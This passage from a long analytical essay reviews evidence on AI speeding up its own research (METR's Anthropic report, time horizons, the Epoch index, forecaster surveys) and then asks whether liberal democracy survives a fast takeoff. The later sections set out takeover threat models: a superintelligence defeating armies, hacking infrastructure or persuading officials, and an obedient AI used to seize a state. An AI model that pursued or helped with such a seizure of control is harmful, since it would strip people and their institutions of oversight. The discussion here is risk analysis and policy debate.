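Some of the best criticism of the report has come from people at Anthropic's competitors, writing in a personal capacity. Ball mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. They object that, because of the redactions, METR's case falls short of rigorous evidence, and that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster.

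METR found that Anthropic's training compute has kept growing, but no faster than before, so it can't explain why progress has sped up. Ball replies that training is only one use of chips. Anthropic's software engineering, experiment design and data analysis increasingly run on *inference compute*, the computing power that runs models after training. Every leading lab has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

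Cunningham and colleagues cite a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

This objection works against some conclusions but not others. An AI agent that finds a better training method has contributed to research, even if it needed many chips to do so. High spending on inference is therefore compatible with METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, and is what one would expect if the claim were true. But a lab can't increase a budget 100-fold every six months for long. If the acceleration depends on such growth, it could fade once money or chips run short.

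Ball also argues that METR has good evidence of *weak recursion* and almost none of *strong recursion*. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for building more railways. Strong recursion is when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that people usually specify those tasks.

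Ball is right about this, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. However, a takeoff can speed up a good deal while people still choose the tasks. Ball writes that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than any seen so far, and could make the best systems considerably more dangerous. He disagrees with the people most alarmed by the report mainly about what to do. He opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, but supports placing outside evaluators inside the largest companies and auditing their safety practices.

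### Time horizons

The public can follow two other measures of progress. One is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The "nearly five hours" in the title therefore refers to tasks the model fails about half the time.

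METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the older rate and about 17-fold at the newer one. On this measure, progress had sped up before the period in which METR found Anthropic's acceleration.

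The measure stops being useful for the models that matter most now. To test whether a model can do 40-hour tasks, METR needs enough of them, and they are expensive to create and to have people attempt. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited test data. By May 2026, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The test could not reliably distinguish a newer model with a 30-hour horizon from one with a 300-hour horizon.

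### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids some of this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that harder tests can still separate the best models after they have mastered the easier ones. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. It also found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with the labs' greater use of reinforcement learning.

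Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to the historical data, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of the four measures.

Epoch AI's public index shows one acceleration in 2024 and a fairly steady pace afterwards. In its more recent figures, the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. The index shows no sign of the later doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

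There are several possible reasons for the difference. Epoch tracks the best score from any company, so a company that is behind could speed up without affecting the trend. Epoch also can't include models that a lab keeps to itself. The two indices also contain different tests. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear explanation of how they differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic tasks (tasks where the AI takes a series of actions by itself), while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because he thinks coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

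The scores are also too imprecise to reveal a recent change quickly. Epoch gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval of 129.9 to 138.7. That interval spans about seven months of progress at 15 points a year. An acceleration that began in the summer might not be clearly visible in the index until well into the following year.

### How much of the research AI does

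Benchmarks test what a model can do but don't measure how much it contributes to research. To estimate that contribution, Anthropic published an index in September of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

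Generous grading is unlikely to explain all of an increase this large, but the increase does not translate directly into faster research. Claude might lead the quarter of the work that was easiest to hand over, while the rest took as long as before. The index is therefore a better measure of how far automation has progressed than of how much research has sped up.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat. That is some evidence against assuming that every lab has accelerated as much as Anthropic seems to have. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns a different company and includes later data.

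Another approach starts with the amount of code researchers produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. He had to assume that code is as valuable per line as it used to be and no more verbose, which is doubtful because AI tends to write a lot of code. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

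### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

A lab could double its pace of progress without accelerating any further. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published a test for whether an acceleration would sustain itself without more staff or chips.

In their test, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

r × e × s > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, as before, and e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. The third number, s, describes how many points a lab gains from better software. Cunningham and colleagues estimate s at about 6.5, based on how scores have risen with training compute. This implies that gaining one point requires software that is about 17% more efficient.

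For r, they divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so r = ln(3) ÷ ln(3) = 1. The acceleration then sustains itself if

e > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

So each extra index point must add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these numbers, Anthropic would have passed the test if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

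To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff had meanwhile reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gives

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so they conclude that the feedback loops are probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

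They describe this as a very rough calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the answer. The threshold depends heavily on how fast software improves. They use an estimate of threefold a year, which covers only pretraining, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. The table applies their formula to different growth rates.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | r | Research effort that one index point must add |
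|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 32% |

If software efficiency grows tenfold and research effort only threefold, the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% per point is enough. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold now that labs run so many AI agents, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues know this but lack the figures to correct for it.

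The 9% is no more reliable than the 15%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the fourfold claim to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It calls the claim very unlikely on that interpretation. If the true gain was only twofold, each point added about 4% instead of 9%. The fourfold claim also came from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, not the model at the end of the 16 points.

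Labour is also only one input into research. If labour has a third of the weight and computing power has the rest, a fourfold gain in labour adds only about 3% per point to total research effort.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of them added about 17%, which is above the original threshold. In more recent polls of Anthropic staff, reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. That gain would also exceed the threshold if fewer than about 4.5 index points separate the two models, but METR's low opinion of these polls is a good reason not to take them at face value.

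The same numbers show how AI could double the pace of research without sustaining the acceleration. With r at 1, s at 6.5 and e at 0.087, the product is about 0.56. Suppose people improve a lab's software by some amount. The better AI then contributes a further improvement 0.56 times as large, that one leads to another 0.56 times as large again, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

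times the original improvement. If the lab kept adding staff and chips at a steady rate, its software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. But if it stopped adding them, progress would slow down. Only when the product reaches 1 does the sum grow without limit.

METR's doubling is therefore about what we might expect from a loop well short of sustaining itself, though the close match is partly luck, since every number in the calculation is uncertain. The doubling is also compatible with a loop that can already sustain itself and is just starting to accelerate, because both would look much the same at first.

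The product may still be below 1, but that wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff. If labs could keep increasing their other inputs, the pace would eventually be five times what it would be without feedback at a product of 0.8, and ten times at 0.9. A tenfold pace would be a fast takeoff even though the acceleration never became self-sustaining. For the product to rise from 0.56 to 0.9 with r and s unchanged, each index point would need to add about 14% to research effort instead of 9%.

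Better data from inside the labs could narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues could find almost no public data on what the labs spend on running AI models for research.

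## How likely do forecasters and researchers think a fast takeoff is?

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters estimated a roughly 20% to 65% chance that AI would surpass human experts at nearly everything within one to two years. AI can't yet do research as well as leading human experts, so if it overtook them that soon, the whole takeoff would have to happen within a year or two, and perhaps within a few months. Estimates in a 2025 survey were lower, and the forecasters who gave the higher ones are a small group who rely on much of the same evidence.

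### Arrival dates

Many published forecasts concern when advanced AI will arrive, not how fast it will improve afterwards. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events in general). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

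These dates count against any takeoff in the near future, but they are not evidence that a takeoff would be slow. Multiplying the experts' figures gives only about a 20% chance that AI will reach the panel's standard by 2039, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

The panel's forecasts, made months before METR's November report on Anthropic, already looked too slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 as four hours. One more doubling would reach eight hours, and that takes about seven months even at METR's older, slower rate. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

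### A pilot survey on acceleration

METR (2025) asked about something much closer to takeoff speed, the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of *effective compute* before 2029. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters.

Effective compute combines bigger training runs and better algorithms in one number. Forecasters compare a new model with an old one by estimating how much more computing power developers would have needed to match the new model using the old algorithms. If the new model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute rose fourfold.

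A threefold acceleration means that effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two. Progress that used to take a year would then take four months, which is at the slower end of what counts as a fast takeoff.

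The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly, and that progress in post-training was the most likely to speed up.

METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. So the groups had differed mainly because they expected AI to develop differently, and they largely agreed about what would follow if it became that good at research. They thought they would learn little from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters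 remained much more sceptical.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Asking both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

There were only eight experts, so one changed answer could noticeably move the median. METR acknowledges that the experts were also unrepresentative of AI researchers. All of them had some experience forecasting AI trends, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

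The 20% and 8% figures cover only the short period before the deadline, so the probability each respondent would give to a fast takeoff at any time could be a good deal higher. Someone who expected a very fast takeoff in 2032, for example, could have answered 1%. The figures also date from August 2025, before there was good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled would not meet the threefold threshold, but it would probably have raised the superforecasters' 8%.

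### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked at the reasons behind such views. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers out of the 182 they had invited. They found seven of the 25 through published papers on topics like recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at AI conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from other participants. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

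Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that it would lead to explosive growth. At least 11 therefore did both. Someone can consistently doubt that an explosion will happen and still think the possibility is among the worst dangers in the field. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

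The main split was between company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path of small improvements towards automated AI research, and academics, who more often expected it to require new breakthroughs. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional.

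Company researchers and academics can each attribute the other's opinion to something other than evidence. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be wrong, and that experience partly informs their confidence. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said that someone there who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being treated as a crackpot. But the company researchers' confidence also partly reflects who chose to work there, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. The companies also benefit when investors share that belief.

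Field and colleagues did not ask for probabilities. Their participants were not a random sample, so we can't infer from 16 out of 25 what share of all AI researchers are sceptical. A single researcher developed the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude did some of the sorting. The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

### The AI Futures Project

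The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to being superintelligent within 2027.

By the end of 2025, the group expected takeoff to start later. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it moved its median for full coding automation back by about three to five years, mainly because it had improved its model of how AI would speed up research, and less because of new evidence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

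Forecast timelines then began to shorten again. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes to the forecasts.

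METR's report led to a much larger revision. On 10 November, five days after its release, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had previously been around 2030.

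They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. This forecast is more informative about takeoff speed than their date for the AI researcher, because if both systems arrived in 2027, only months would separate them.

The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, with these results:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
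|---|---|
| Its own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each point on a capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

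These methods aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They rely heavily on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, including the staff reports that METR considered very weak evidence. If Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary spurt, several of these dates would be wrong for the same reason.

The February date is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues take METR's findings to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. To get the new date, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. But a model that gave the actual outcome such low odds may be flawed, and it isn't obvious that its most extreme runs would give a better forecast. The group tried to work out what had gone wrong but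 reached no firm conclusion.

Its measurements have also changed very quickly. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's estimate, AI had been giving researchers only 17% of the speed-up that *AI 2027* predicted by that point. In November the group estimated that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that fast, but it seems at least as likely that one of the estimates was badly off.

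The group deserves credit for publishing numerical predictions and grading them. Some of the scenario's predictions that looked too aggressive turned out to be too cautious. One of the forecasters noted in reply to Second Thoughts that the leading labs' revenue had since overtaken what *AI 2027* predicted. But the group's median forecasts shifted later by years in 2025, then earlier by years in 2026, so the latest ones could easily change again.

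### Why Christiano is more worried

Paul Christiano was the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, so his statements in November attracted a lot of attention. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the chance of an AI takeover (AI seizing control from people) over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." He agreed that the risk was real even within 6 to 12 months. He would put it well above 10% if developers proceeded without precautions that slowed them significantly.

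The interview's headline is that we could be 12 months away from AI that can overthrow the government. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. His estimate for an AI takeover within a year is lower, at 10%, because a superintelligence might not try to seize control, or might fail. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he gives roughly even odds of a takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate has no one-year limit, so it doesn't conflict with the 10%.

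Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is the estimate that matters most for takeoff speed. AI does not yet match leading researchers, so if superintelligence arrived within a year, the takeoff would have taken less than a year. His estimate therefore implies at least a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff at some point, if development continues without a slowdown.

He gave some of his reasons in a Toronto lecture, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He said that AI progress had sped up over the past year, most visibly in mathematics, where he argued that AI had brought more advances in October alone than the previous decade had. He thinks machine learning could speed up in the same way, because the two fields are similar and automating AI research is a major goal for AI companies.

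The comparison between mathematics and machine learning has limits, some of which Christiano points out himself. Machine learning is messier, depends more on computing power, and often produces results that take longer to check. But mathematicians also had reason to think their best work needed rare human judgement, and AI has now done a good deal of that work. This should make people less confident that the need for human judgement will keep AI research slow.

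Much of Christiano's 2018 argument still holds, since useful AI did improve gradually. However, he also expected AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, and world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence came next year and soon doubled output within a single year, the takeoff would be fast by his test, because no four-year doubling would have come first.

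His new view does not settle the matter, but a forecaster who departs from the view he was known for is more persuasive than one who repeats it. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the prediction that a government could be overthrown as early as May 2027 as an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks. Most of them think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away.

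### Sceptics before and after METR's report

Some of the best-known scepticism predates METR's report. In September, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He may well be right, but he was judging what one system can do, not how quickly its successors will improve.

In September, Ramez Naam doubted that an intelligence explosion was under way. In more recent criticism, written after METR's report, he compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their companies. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

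Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Accounting for this could reduce the gap at OpenAI to about threefold. But Naam is right that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and that a system with a long time horizon on a benchmark may be much less useful in a laboratory.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take around 15 months at the rate METR has measured since 2024, or about three years at its older rate. If performance on real work grew as fast as benchmark performance, Naam's figures would only push the forecast dates back. But he also makes the stronger claim that performance on real work is growing much more slowly. He finds that at OpenAI it fell further behind the projections between June and October.

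That is good evidence against simply extending METR's chart, though a few months at one company can't establish a long-term trend. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. And AI can speed up research without doing long tasks alone, which METR thinks is mostly how it helps at Anthropic. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the case for a fast takeoff in 2027 would be considerably weaker.

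Even people who doubt a takeoff in 2027 give it a substantial chance. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

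### Why the estimates differ

Forecasters often answer different questions, even when they use the same words. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Field and colleagues told their participants it meant exponential growth that eventually needs no human help. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed AI that surpasses every human expert by a certain date. One person could reasonably give these three events chances of nearly zero, 60% and 20%, respectively.

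In his estimate of one in three, Christiano assumes that nobody slows down, and the AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption for 2027. Someone who thinks a long pause is likely could accept the reasoning behind both forecasts and still give a much lower overall chance of a fast takeoff.

We also shouldn't count each alarmed forecaster as a separate piece of evidence. The AI Futures Project says that METR's report influenced its revision more than anything else, and the public can't see most of the evidence behind that report. Mother Jones describes the people involved as a small world. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has also warned that superintelligence could be close, is married to Christiano. They may all be right, but if METR has misread Anthropic's data, several of them are probably wrong for the same reason.

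We can't yet use track records to decide whom to believe. The AI Futures Project has made detailed public predictions for less than two years. Superforecasters have longer records, but on ordinary events such as elections, and nobody has a record of predicting takeoffs. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks. That is a reason to move their forecast dates earlier, but it doesn't show how fast AI would improve after reaching human level.

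An estimate of 30% for the chance of a fast takeoff in the next few years is therefore hard to defend over 10% or 50%, but 1% is even harder to defend. The superforecasters in METR's pilot, the more sceptical of its two groups, gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance before the evidence from Anthropic appeared. Erdil gives something more extreme a 20% chance, even though he expects full automation to take until about 2040. Nobody yet has strong enough evidence that a shortage of chips, data or human judgement will keep AI research slow to be confident that both estimates are far too high.

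## Why might liberal institutions fail in a rapid takeoff?

Courts, legislatures and elections restrain powerful people only when those people can't simply ignore them. Dickens thinks that whoever controls a superintelligence could ignore them all. He doesn't set out his argument formally in "By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy", but it amounts to this:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no person or group can defeat everyone else.
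2. Whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat any opposition.
3. In a fast takeoff, somebody would gain that control before anyone else was strong enough to resist.
4. After a fast takeoff, liberal democracy would therefore survive only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it to.

Dickens imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. He says the example would work with any developer. The president could send the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence would defeat the army. Congress could order DARPA to hand the system over, and DARPA could refuse.

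The AI in this example works exactly as its owner intends, so the argument applies even if researchers solve alignment. Obedience may even make things worse, because an AI that always obeys its owner will also obey an illegal order. Having a democracy build the system first doesn't help much either, because a few officials or executives would instruct the AI rather than voters, and one of them might prefer to stay in power.

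### Does freedom depend on a balance of power?

A good deal of history supports the claim that liberal democracy needs a balance of power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe free societies as living in a *narrow corridor* between a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights and one too strong for society to restrain. Both the state and the groups that make up society keep trying to gain power, so a country has to work constantly to stay in the corridor.

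Bullock and colleagues argue that free institutions do not enforce themselves, and that technology helps keep them stable. They cite van Noort, who argued that factory employment made "mass mobilization both more likely to occur and more costly to suppress". This gave workers leverage, and in the early twentieth century democratic governments offered them social insurance and formal collective bargaining. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the technology of liberalism* similarly argues that rulers had more reason to care what peasants thought once it was easy to teach a peasant to shoot a knight.

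However, Soviet citizens were not free, even though the Soviet Union had enormous factories and a mass army. A government's dependence on ordinary people seems to help liberty without guaranteeing it.

The balance can also be within a single government. An American president commands forces that no domestic opponent could beat, but presidents have still left office after losing elections, partly because a president who tried to stay would need help from soldiers and officials, and many of them might refuse. So the claim is most convincing if the people who could defeat a leader include the leader's own staff.

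Societies have stayed in the corridor partly by adapting to new technology, but adapting has taken a long time. Factories spread through Britain in the first half of the nineteenth century, but Parliament did not create national insurance until 1911. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are encouraged that liberal institutions survived industrialisation and the atomic age, but nobody has seen them adapt to changes that large within a year or two.

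AI could push a country out of the corridor by making the state either too strong or too weak. A government can only regulate what it can measure, and AI could let it monitor and predict individual citizens' behavior in far more detail. But if powerful AI spread quickly to private groups, those groups might become too strong for the state to control. The resulting disorder would be a different failure of liberal institutions from the concentration of power that worries Dickens. Bullock and colleagues base their account of how free societies developed on history, but what they write about advanced AI is conjecture.

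### Could the owner of a superintelligence defeat everyone?

This is the most disputed part of the argument, and Dickens says little to defend it. He refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat humanity. Dickens thinks the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence that obeys its owner. The two cases differ in at least one way, because the police may know where to find a human owner.

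Critics reply that superior force often fails to bring political control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not establish a lasting government in either country. It was also the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not become a world dictatorship.

Military and economic power also depend on factories, materials and people. An AI in a data centre runs on electricity that somebody else may be able to cut off. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since scientists would still need time to run experiments and companies to set up supply chains for specialised materials. In his interview with ECPS, Davidson mentions two companies that the AI industry can't easily replace. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips,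 and TSMC, in Taiwan, produces roughly half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity.

These are good reasons to doubt that the owner of a superintelligence could take over the world within weeks, but they are less reassuring over a year or two. Stopping Dutch exports of lithography machines would slow the supply of new chips, but a software intelligence explosion would run on chips that companies already had. The owner might not need to build factories or weapons if the AI could hack into existing ones or persuade the people in charge of them to cooperate.

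The historical comparisons are also weaker than they look, because nuclear weapons can destroy a city but can't do the work of governing it, such as reading everyone's messages, staffing a tax office or arresting a particular journalist. American forces in Afghanistan struggled partly because they needed local people to do such work. AI that could do it would remove part of that difficulty, at least where there were enough robots and cameras.

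Dickens also assumes more than he needs to for liberal democracy to end in one country. A president or general who already commands an army would only need an AI that could replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey, not one that could defeat the army. But for the de facto global dictatorship Dickens also predicts, the AI's owner would have to defeat other countries.

Nobody has controlled a superintelligence, so both sides are guessing about what one could do. It seems much more likely that a superintelligence could help somebody take over a state from the inside than that it could conquer the world from a data centre.

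### Laws take longer than a takeoff might

There is already evidence that legislatures are slow. The table gives the main dates for two laws on advanced AI. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI, and New York's RAISE Act concerns the safety of the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | April 2021 | March 2025 |
| Passed by legislators | March to May 2024 | June 2025 |
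| Became law | August 2024 | December 2025 |
| First duties apply | February 2025 | January 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems apply | December 2027 and August 2028 | – |
| Time from proposal to first duties | about 45 months | about 22 months |

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date for the RAISE Act.

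In the example, AI software improves 512-fold in the 17 months or so after full automation. If that had begun when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it would have finished in September 2022, before either the European Parliament or the governments of the member states had agreed on their own version of the law.

New York was much faster, but a 17-month takeoff that started when legislators introduced the RAISE Act would still have ended in August 2026, with the law signed but not yet in effect. The timing is also worse than it looks from these dates, because most of the progress comes near the end. The software would have improved about sixfold by the time the governor signed the Act, a little over nine months in, and by a further factor of more than 80 over the remaining months.

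A takeoff of this length could begin and end between two US congressional elections, which are two years apart. Voters who disliked how their representatives were handling it could not replace them until it was over.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to legislatures, since nobody treated either law as an emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But rushed laws get little scrutiny and often give more power to the executive, which may be the branch that most needs restraining. Davidson sees the same danger in handing decisions to one trusted leader to keep up.

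Legislators also have to know there is an emergency. Davidson points out that people can see a data centre going up and object to it, whereas a company could improve its algorithms very quickly without outsiders realising. Existing laws might not reveal this. Chan and colleagues looked at several sets of reporting rules, including the RAISE Act, and found that the rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which measurements to report.

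AI might cause other emergencies at the same time. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A government that faced several such threats in a year might govern mostly by emergency powers, even if nobody in it intended to weaken democracy.

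Davidson thinks political crises might speed up along with technology, perhaps tenfold. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. If a similar crisis moved ten times faster, leaders would have about 31 hours. Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards an air strike and took several days to settle on a blockade, so the outcome could have been very different with less time.

Davidson says he can't fully defend this prediction, and it is the weakest part of the case about speed. Faster AI research would not by itself speed up everything else in politics. A cyberattack could happen at the speed of software, but ships and soldiers would still take days to arrive. The 17 months also depend on one set of assumptions. With lower returns to research, the same improvement takes more than six years, which would leave time for the RAISE Act and probably for most of the AI Act.

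### A small lead could become a large one

The argument also requires that nobody else catch up in time. At today's pace, being slightly behind matters little. Chan and colleagues cite Edwards and Emberson's May 2026 finding that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. A university, a newspaper or a small country can therefore soon have something close to what the leading companies sell.

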